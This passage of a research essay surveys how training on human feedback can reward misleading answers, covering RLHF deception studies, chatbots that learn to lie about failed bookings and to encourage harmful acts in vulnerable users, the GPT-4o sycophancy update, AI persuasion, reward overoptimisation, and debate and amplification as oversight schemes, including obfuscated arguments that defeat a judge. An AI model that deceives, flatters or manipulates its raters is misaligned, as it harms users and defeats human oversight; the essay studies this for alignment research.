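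These numbers need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages very short during training. According to a check with GPT-4o, the remaining text was too short to settle 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never received the passage. Since neither the model being trained nor the reward model usually had the text needed to identify the right answer, the training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

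Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the original result but probably not all of it. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

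Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. This is a fair description of many raters, but it limits the finding to judges who cannot check the answer. The repeat of the experiment suggests that honest answers can score higher when the judge is better informed. Someone who rates a summary without reading the article is closer to the judge in the original experiment.

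### Users who are easier to fool

The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had already helped demonstrate this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Companies get this kind of feedback from real users for free.

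In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user could not see this. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported them, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. The chatbot had been given safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well in these settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

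Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

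Such a small group can matter because a model can learn to respond differently to each kind of user it can recognise. Suppose J is 0.6 for 98% of users and −0.5 for the other 2%. The average is 0.578, which looks good, but a model that can tell the groups apart can learn to give the 2% bad answers, because those users reward them.

The obvious remedies were disappointing. Adding safety examples, until they made up as much as three quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

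The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. Paid raters should also be harder to target than users, because the model normally has no information about which rater will judge an answer and can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. It is also unclear whether personal information makes a system much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one experiment in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. Still, the chatbot in the simulation mainly needed to identify users it could safely mislead, which is easier than finding the best argument for each person.

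### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

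Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it, which the company later called the wrong decision. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

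The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, whether users liked the answers. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The update combined several changes, and the company describes its explanation as an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage came from the ratings.

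The episode also counts in favour of human judgement, because people noticed the problem within days of the release, and expert testers had partly noticed it beforehand. But the testers applied a different standard from the users in the trial, who were presumably right about which answers they enjoyed, and OpenAI had to decide which group to believe.

### What a conversation can do to a judge

The most thorough recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders across four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Both they and the AI systems tried to persuade ordinary participants in online studies.

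In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters moved the ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could earn bonuses. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

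The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

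The experiment shows how far h can move in 15 minutes, and that the person may not notice bad evidence. It reveals little about how well an expert judge would resist persuasion, and it did not involve training on anyone's verdicts. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, but a reward for approval would encourage a system to discover the same methods without instructions.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer could get a sounder verdict by asking for it later, but waiting months would severely hamper a training loop. Limiting the system to short replies, or perhaps letting an opponent argue the other side, could also make the verdict sounder.

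### When the reward itself is corrupt

These experiments all have a similar structure, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) described in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Let T(s) be the true reward of a situation s, between 0 and 1. The program never sees it. It sees

O(s) = C(s, T(s))

where C is a *corruption function* that may distort the reward differently in each situation. In one of their examples, a program in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets. Its observed reward was high, but it lost every race. Like any systematic error, this one survives averaging.

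Everitt and colleagues proved that if any corruption is possible, no learning method can reliably find out the true reward. For every possible world, there is a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − T(s) and the corruption function turns x into C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is

C(s, 1 − (1 − T(s))) = C(s, T(s))

which is exactly what the program sees in the original world. It therefore behaves in the same way in both. If it earns 80 out of a possible 100 in one world, it earns only 20 in the other. In the worst case, its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half as large as that of any other policy, however foolish.

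Suppose raters always approve of flattering summaries. The summaries may be good and the raters right, or the summaries may be bad and the raters wrong about them. The approvals fit both explanations. In practice, nobody thinks every kind of corruption is equally plausible, so the theorem doesn't make the problem hopeless. But a developer needs knowledge from somewhere other than the verdicts to rule out the second explanation.

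One way is to assume that the reward is certainly correct in some *safe* situations and wrong in at most a limited number of others. In Go, every finished board is safe in this sense. For raters, the safe situations might be short answers about facts they know well, which don't include the hard cases that matter most. Everitt and colleagues found that even with this assumption, and in an environment that makes learning easy, a program designed to allow for reward errors can still do almost as badly as possible.

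They had more success with two other ideas. One is to give the program more sources of information about what is good, such as stories or extra assessments from a supervisor. The other is to choose at random among the options with high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. Suppose 100 options look excellent and five of them are corrupt. The highest-scoring option may well be corrupt, but a random choice among the 100 avoids the corrupt ones 95% of the time. Random choice works only while good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

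### Whose preferences count when they change

This theory assumes that a true reward exists and stays the same. That makes sense when a person misreads an answer or a booking fails. It is less clear what the true reward is once the system has changed what a person wants.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this case. They let the reward depend on a person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences and corresponds to h. The system's actions can change that state. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, and he would come to believe them. Bob now rates this at −100, and he currently objects to it even for a future in which he believes the theories. Once he believed them, he would rate it at +100 and want it to continue.

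One natural rule is to add up how Bob feels at each moment. If doing nothing counts as 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories give −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so under this rule the AI should convert him. Another is to go by Bob's preferences at the start. This protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he is already a believer, it implies that the AI should keep him one, even if he begins to have doubts.

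Serving Derek's initial preferences can also harm him in the opposite way. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though his later self rates this −10 at every step.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found a serious problem with each:

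| Whose preferences decide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Only the person whom the AI has already influenced has a say |
| The person's at the start | The AI may lock in old views, or serve an ambition that the person later regrets |
| Those they would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help them develop better ones, and Derek still becomes a poet |
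| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| The person's right now, with no thought for later | The AI may choose clickbait |
| Those of an ideal version of the person | Someone has to decide what the ideal is |
| Those of every version of the person that the AI could bring about, all of whom must prefer the result to having no AI | In cases like Bob's, only doing nothing passes |

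They see ordinary human feedback training as closest to the second rule, because raters give their verdicts after the system has had a chance to influence them.

More formal detail would not settle the choice. The numbers could stay the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child hates now but would later be glad of. Most people would object to the first kind of influence and accept the second. That distinction depends on a judgement about what is worth believing or learning, so choosing the judge brings back the value-laden part of the task.

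Changing how far ahead the system plans does not remove the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it may serve clickbait and lose the user's trust later. A system that looks further ahead avoids the clickbait but has time to benefit from converting him. OpenAI's complaint about short-term feedback is therefore reasonable, but longer-term feedback would have risks too.

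Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. When friends' wishes change, people usually find acceptable ways to help them without a general theory of how to do it, and an AI system might do the same. That would be enough for a useful assistant, but it would fall far short of a standard that a system could safely be trained to optimise over millions of rounds.

### Keeping the optimisation limited

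Most developers limit how far they optimise for human approval. They train for a while, penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, collect new verdicts and stop. On one view, the failures above come from optimising too much, and a developer who optimises moderately gets most of the benefit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) provides good evidence for part of this. Gao and colleagues trained reward models on verdicts from a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for people, so they could measure how good answers were by the gold model's standard. They measured how far the answering model had moved from its starting point as a KL divergence, K, which is 0 if the answer probabilities have not changed. For example, always giving the best of 100 sampled answers corresponds to a K of about 3.6.

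With d as the square root of K, the true score followed the curve

gain = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The gain rises quickly, reaches a peak and then falls. If α were 2 and β were 1, the peak would be at K ≈ 7.4, and by K ≈ 55 the model would be no better than when it started. The proxy reward gives no warning of this. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem.

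More data pushes the limit back, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified model, it is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the most they can help a system do is pick the best of those. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

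With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is about 5.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by 8%, to 5.6σ. Doubling the limit would take more than 10²² comparisons. The distance the model can usefully move also grows slowly, by about 2.3 units of K for every tenfold increase in data. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-log pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and it fitted the results closely.

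These studies support limiting optimisation, but they cover only part of the problem. Each study measures quality by the verdict of another AI model, which counts as correct by definition and which the system cannot persuade or change. The experiments therefore measure what happens when a system is trained too far against an imperfect copy of the judge, the second of Karpathy's two complaints. If the judge also makes mistakes about answers, real quality could peak earlier than these curves suggest, and the gold score would not show it.

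Collecting new verdicts also works best against errors in the copy, as it did for Christiano and colleagues. But Williams and colleagues collected new feedback on the latest chatbot in every round, and the chatbot learned from that feedback to manipulate users. If a system has already converted Bob to conspiracy theories, he will approve of them when asked again.

The practical case for human evaluation is still strong for ordinary products. In Chandna and colleagues' repeat of the reading experiment, a reward model based on website visitors' votes raised accuracy by 23 points once it had the passage. OpenAI could undo its mistake quickly because the previous version was still available and worked well. A developer who wants an assistant somewhat better than last year's can accept a modest gain and check it carefully.

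For larger gains, a developer could take many small steps, starting each from the latest improved model and collecting new verdicts. AlphaGo Zero also improved step by step, but its versions always played each other under the same rules. With human verdicts, any change in h carries over to the next step, so the judges may gradually come to prefer whatever the system has been giving them. Penalising distance from the first model would limit this drift, but it would also limit the improvement. AlphaGo Zero's first model played at random, and a strong enough penalty would have kept later versions playing almost at random.

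## Whether debate or step-by-step amplification can make up for a fallible judge

Two proposals copy more of AlphaGo Zero's design instead of limiting how long a system trains. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a person, who should have to settle only a small point. In *amplification*, a system breaks hard questions into easier ones, combines the answers and trains on the result, without anyone giving a final verdict.

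### Debate as a game with a human scorer

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two copies of an AI system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both copies train by self-play to win. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the opening answer, because training has rewarded opening answers that hold up against the other side's objections.

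"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can add nothing that would change the judge's mind.

Irving and colleagues compared debate with Go when they proposed it. If AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, recommends a move, an amateur cannot tell whether it is good. But a second copy can play the best reply, the first copy can answer it, and so on to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge, and they take this as a reason to expect superhuman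 performance from debate. However, because debate uses a human judge instead of the rules, it keeps AlphaZero's self-play but loses z, the game result determined by the rules.

The argument that debate can make up for a fallible judge rests on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is an empirical question and that the claim may hold in some settings and not in others.

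### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can do only quick calculations. Alone, H can answer only easy questions. If one system proposes answers, H can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as a sudoku. With two debaters, the first has a winning case on question q if

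∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play and enough statements, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These include working out perfect play in any game of limited length.

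Their example of counting prime numbers shows how debate can help a judge check a total without counting it. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, of which 95 are below 500 and 73 above. Suppose Alice claims 169. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and at least one count will be too high, so she might say 96 and 73. Bob points to the false count, and she has to split that half too. After about ten halvings a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For the primes up to a 100-digit number, about 332 halvings would be enough, though no computer could ever list them all.

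The judge does have to be right about that last number. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime. Alice can count 91 as her extra prime and win with a false total, even though the judge is right about the other 999 numbers. A judge who makes a random mistake in one check out of a hundred would do much less harm, because Alice could not plan around the mistakes. So debate should work well despite random errors, but a dishonest debater can exploit systematic ones.

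If the judge believes that 91 is prime, Bob can still point out that 7 × 13 = 91, and the judge can do the multiplication. Debate can correct a mistaken belief if some line of argument leads from it to a point that the judge gets right. Such an argument exists for every composite number, and also for an invented quotation in a summary, since Bob can show that the words are not in the article. But suppose the debaters disagree about whether a summary of a family quarrel is unfair because it leaves out the brother's illness. They can establish that he was ill and that the summary omits it. There may be no simpler fact that settles whether the omission is unfair, and then the judge's opinion decides the question, as it would have without a debate.

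### The image experiment

Irving and colleagues tried a small version of debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it on randomly chosen pixels before the debates and then kept it fixed. The two debaters were search programs that saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit, and the other had to commit to a false one. The debaters took turns revealing pixels, and the judge then chose between the two digits. The honest debater had to win against each of the nine false digits.

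| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Judge after debate | After debate, if the liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

This is a large improvement, given that an adversary in every game wanted the judge to fail. But the debaters could only choose misleading pixels, not fake them, and Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the evidence debaters reveal cannot be a lie. The judge was a network with frozen weights, so a debate could not tire it or change its criteria. Each image also had a correct label.

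The judge's mistakes were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but in debates the successful lies clustered on two digits. Liars found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blame a rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which stopped the honest side from proving that part of an 8 was missing. Debate removed most of the judge's errors but concentrated the rest where the judge was systematically weak, as with the judge who thinks 91 is prime.

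"AI Safety via Debate" also describes an informal version played with people, in which the debaters argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. Lying proved extremely difficult. The paper concedes that someone could accept debate for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start with a wrong moral sentiment and refuse to be argued out of it.

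### Judges who believe what they want to hear

Irving and colleagues list a version of this doubt first among their reasons to worry. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Psychologists call the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion *belief bias*.

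Suggested remedies for biased judging include taking a majority vote, selecting judges who are less prone to the bias, giving better instructions, and finding out which questions people judge badly. Some of these should help with questions of fact. But a vote cannot remove a bias that most voters share, and selecting good judges of fairness requires already having a view of what good judgement about fairness is. Irving and colleagues expect that above some threshold of judge quality, only the debaters' skill limits what debate can do, but they do not know whether people are above that threshold.

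Later theory has dealt with random error by the judge but left systematic error open. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow the judge's verdicts to vary by chance. They prove that an honest debater still wins significantly more often, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human verdicts per debate need not grow with the problem. They leave for future work the questions that human judges systematically get wrong, which debaters might learn to exploit.

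### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, steered away from the weak parts of their case and reinterpreted their own words when pressed.

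The team responded with stricter rules. Each round had to narrow the debate to one disputed claim. Debaters could also cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent, which did not know how the debate had continued and so could not adjust its answers to fit. With human debaters, a teammate played the copy. These rules helped, but in 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could still build an argument whose flaw neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

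A debater can defend a false claim F by picking a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserting both that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second fails because F is false. If A is false, the first fails, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition is false. The debater then defends each assertion with a similar pair, and so on. After ten levels, the argument rests on 1,024 small claims, one of which is false. If nobody knows which one, an opponent who picks a claim at random finds the flaw less than 0.1% of the time.

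The honest opponent may know that F is false but be able to say only that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge can rarely tell the two arguments apart by checking a step, because almost every step in the obfuscated one is also correct. To side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, judges would often have had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

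They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

Because of this problem, weak play can make the result wrong in debate but not in Go, a difference that the comparison with AlphaZero obscures. When KataGo lost its rings of stones, z was still correct. In a debate, if the opponent cannot find the flaw in an argument, the judge awards the win to the wrong side. The theorem avoids this by assuming that both sides play perfectly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving gave the example of a debater who claims that there are no black swans. If there is exactly one in the world, the claim stands unless the opponent can find it.

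### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that an honest opponent doesn't need to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim into parts, and Bob's estimates for the parts show whether his earlier estimate was consistent with them. Alice earns points only if the earlier estimate was off in the direction she named. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

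Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims to be true and one of them is false, but neither player knows which. Alice can't benefit from this flaw because she can't locate it either. Bob can say that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true and that the conclusion, which needs all ten, is false. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

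Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold off a dishonest prover in this way, on average, with not much more computation than the prover uses. The computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so each step must have few subclaims.

The honest prover pays for this protection. Bob can defeat a delicate argument by doubting every part of it a little, so the argument has to be *stable*. If each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, where a small ρ means a robust argument. Take the claim that most studies of a drug favour it, when two thirds of them do. This has ρ = 4. By the same definition, a chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10. For an argument with d levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is only

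1 / ρ^(d+1)

With five levels, the advantage for honesty is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and one in a million for ρ = 10. A single human verdict in the last round can move the payoff by up to one point, so training would have to detect an advantage that is very small by comparison.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a reasonable demand where human judgement is fuzzy, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise claims. This seems right and fits Barnes and Christiano's earlier conclusion. The theory is still changing, though, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first end-to-end version with trained language models, using long documents with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully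 to the theory but still report misaligned incentives.

For a value-laden task, the last round matters most. The proof treats the human verdicts in that round as ground truth and defines the right answer to the whole question from them. In Hart's terms, each of the smallest claims is a game of scorer's discretion, in which the judge cannot be mistaken. If the judge has a blind spot, an estimator who knows about it will set his probabilities to match, and the debate will reach the answer that follows from the blind spot.

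### Experiments with human judges

The newest test with people gives debate moderate support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges recorded their beliefs before reading a debate and judged again afterwards. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. On related subtopics, the share rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data give no evidence of one.

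*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) bears more directly on belief bias because it used COVID-19 claims on which people had strong prior views. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one side, lowered it by 1.3%. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

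Both results leave open whether people need the debate at all. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which assisted judges did no better overall than judges who simply discussed the question with the AI model they were evaluating. The researchers knew of no published test in which any such protocol had beaten this kind of conversation with human judges and a modern model. The 2026 experiment doesn't settle this question, because it measured improvement over the judges' own earlier beliefs.

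All of these experiments scored the judges against known answers. The COVID-19 claims were controversial, but they were claims of fact. No judge had to decide whether a summary was fair or a piece of advice was kind. The OpenAI team even required each puzzle to have one clearly right answer, and ran into trouble with questions where the other side had a reasonable case.

There is a good reason for this gap, which Irving explained in the Future of Life Institute interview: testing debate on normative questions requires a source of truth. He suggested two substitutes. Researchers could show judges two résumés that are identical except that one has a white-sounding name and the other a black-sounding name, and count it as a failure if a debater can use the name to turn the judge against an applicant. Or they could find two experts who agree on an answer and have one argue against it. The résumé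 test checks for only one kind of bias, so a verdict could pass it and still be unfair in other ways. The test with two experts still relies on human judgment because it treats their agreement as the truth.

Work with AI judges has moved faster because they are cheap. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave the first evidence for the effect in its title. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained on mathematics problems with an AI judge's score as the reward. Without debate, the score kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell, but with debate, accuracy could rise along with the score.

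The judge still has to be good enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only when the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability, much as Irving and colleagues had predicted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but in every game the rate fell as the stronger system improved. Scoring in Go does not become less reliable as the players improve, because counting the board is no harder after a game between champions than after one between beginners.

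### Improving a system without a final verdict

Amplification is meant to avoid the need for a judge. It starts with a model that answers questions moderately well. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, the model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The result should be better than the model's immediate answer to the original question. Researchers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, a step called *distillation*, and the improved model answers the subquestions in the next round. This is a form of expert iteration in which careful thinking replaces tree search.

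In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019, first posted in October 2017), Paul Christiano argued that the part of AlphaGo Zero worth copying is the way it takes a method for improving a policy and applies it until the policy stops changing. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises a reward function, and nobody knows where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. If developers had a method that made a policy more capable while preserving its aims, they could repeat it many times without ever scoring the results. Tree search towards some simple goal in the real world would not preserve those aims, but letting the system think longer might. A system whose aims are roughly right could become both smarter and better aligned by thinking.

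If step-by-step amplification works, the system has no final score to inflate and no rater at the end to flatter. But Christiano says in a parenthesis that AlphaGo Zero's improvement method is the tree search together with playing the game out to see who wins. AlphaGo Zero therefore still checks the final result, as part of the improvement step.

Charlie Steiner raised this point in a comment on the post. He wrote that tree search works because it can evaluate later positions and because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the program's predictions from drifting away from reality. He soon withdrew part of the comment after realising that amplification breaks tasks down, rather than searching through the system's own predictions as he had thought. This made the analogy with AlphaGo Zero seem much closer to him. Another reader suggested that amplification is grounded too,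 because at some point a person has to answer without the model's help. Steiner agreed that this was true when collecting training data, but not during the simulated reasoning. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides move at random, and amplification has no comparable signal.

Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is, in a real sense, "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this partly motivated some of his experiments. A system learns nothing from random answers to badly chosen subquestions, so amplification needs a decent starting model and a way of thinking that reliably improves it.

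### Which step corrects the errors

Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, worked out what the improvement step would have to do. He distinguishes a Go program's skill from its aim. A program can try to win and be bad at it, or it can be very good at reaching positions that its value network overrates. AlphaGo Zero's search also steers towards such positions, but it corrects their values as it does so. Retraining the network only approximates what the search found, so it adds errors. The program improves because the search corrects more error than the retraining adds.

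In amplification, distillation will also add errors, and Mennen thinks it may be impossible to prevent them all. The next amplification step therefore has to correct them, and he relies on the human overseer to do it. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let x be the share of answers with some fault in their aims. Suppose each round of amplification removes a fraction k of the faults and distillation then adds a share e of new ones. After each round,

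new x = (1 − k) × x + e

and x settles at e/k. If distillation adds two percentage points per round and the overseer catches half of the faults, x settles at 4%. If the overseer catches one fault in twenty, it settles at 40%. If the overseer catches none, the faults accumulate for as long as training continues.

For a fault that the overseer shares, k is zero. In the interview, Irving gave the example of several people assessing a job application by breaking the decision into smaller questions. None of them wants to be racist, but they never think to ask whether the applicant's name is influencing them. The bias therefore enters each small answer and remains in the combined answer, and more thinking of the same kind would not remove it.

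Obfuscation affects amplification too. A person may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and the resulting tree of questions can look just like a good one. In the discussion below their report, Barnes and Christiano argued that people cannot always tell a bad tree from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

### Which properties of game rules the proposals restore

Debate and amplification both extend human judgement to questions that people could not assess directly, and reduce the human effort required. They do less to give human judgement the other properties of game rules.

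| Property of game rules | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| The rules define success | Assumes that the judge is right about the claim on which the debate ends | Assumes that the starting model's aims are right and that longer thinking preserves them |
| The same result always gets the same verdict | Can tolerate random variation, but assumes no exploitable pattern in it | Gives no final verdict, but assumes that people split and combine questions soundly |
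| Every finished attempt gets a verdict | Partly restores this, where a short debate can reach something the judge can assess | Partly restores this, where people can break the question down |
| Play cannot change the rules | Partly restores this, if the opponent can expose manipulation and the judge listens | Removes the reward for flattering a judge, but assumes that the model's answers do not mislead the overseer |
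| Verdicts are cheap | Largely restores this, with short debates and a model that predicts the judge | Largely restores this, once models have learned to split and combine questions |

Irving and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by training the system that asks the subquestions as an opponent of the system that answers them. The opponent would have a reason to ask about the name on the résumé, something the well-meaning assessors never asked about. The assessors would then have to recognise that the name should not count. Most people today would do so at once, but an opponent can correct only the prejudices its judges are already prepared to give up.

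## Proofs, tests, measurements and rubrics in place of human verdicts

Debate and amplification still need a person, either to settle the final small question or to split up the original big one. A developer can also try to replace the person with something a machine can check exactly, as DeepSeek did for mathematics and programming. Such a check can serve as game rules only if the system cannot pass by corrupting it and passing means doing the task well.

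### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics comes closest to having rules like those of a game. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

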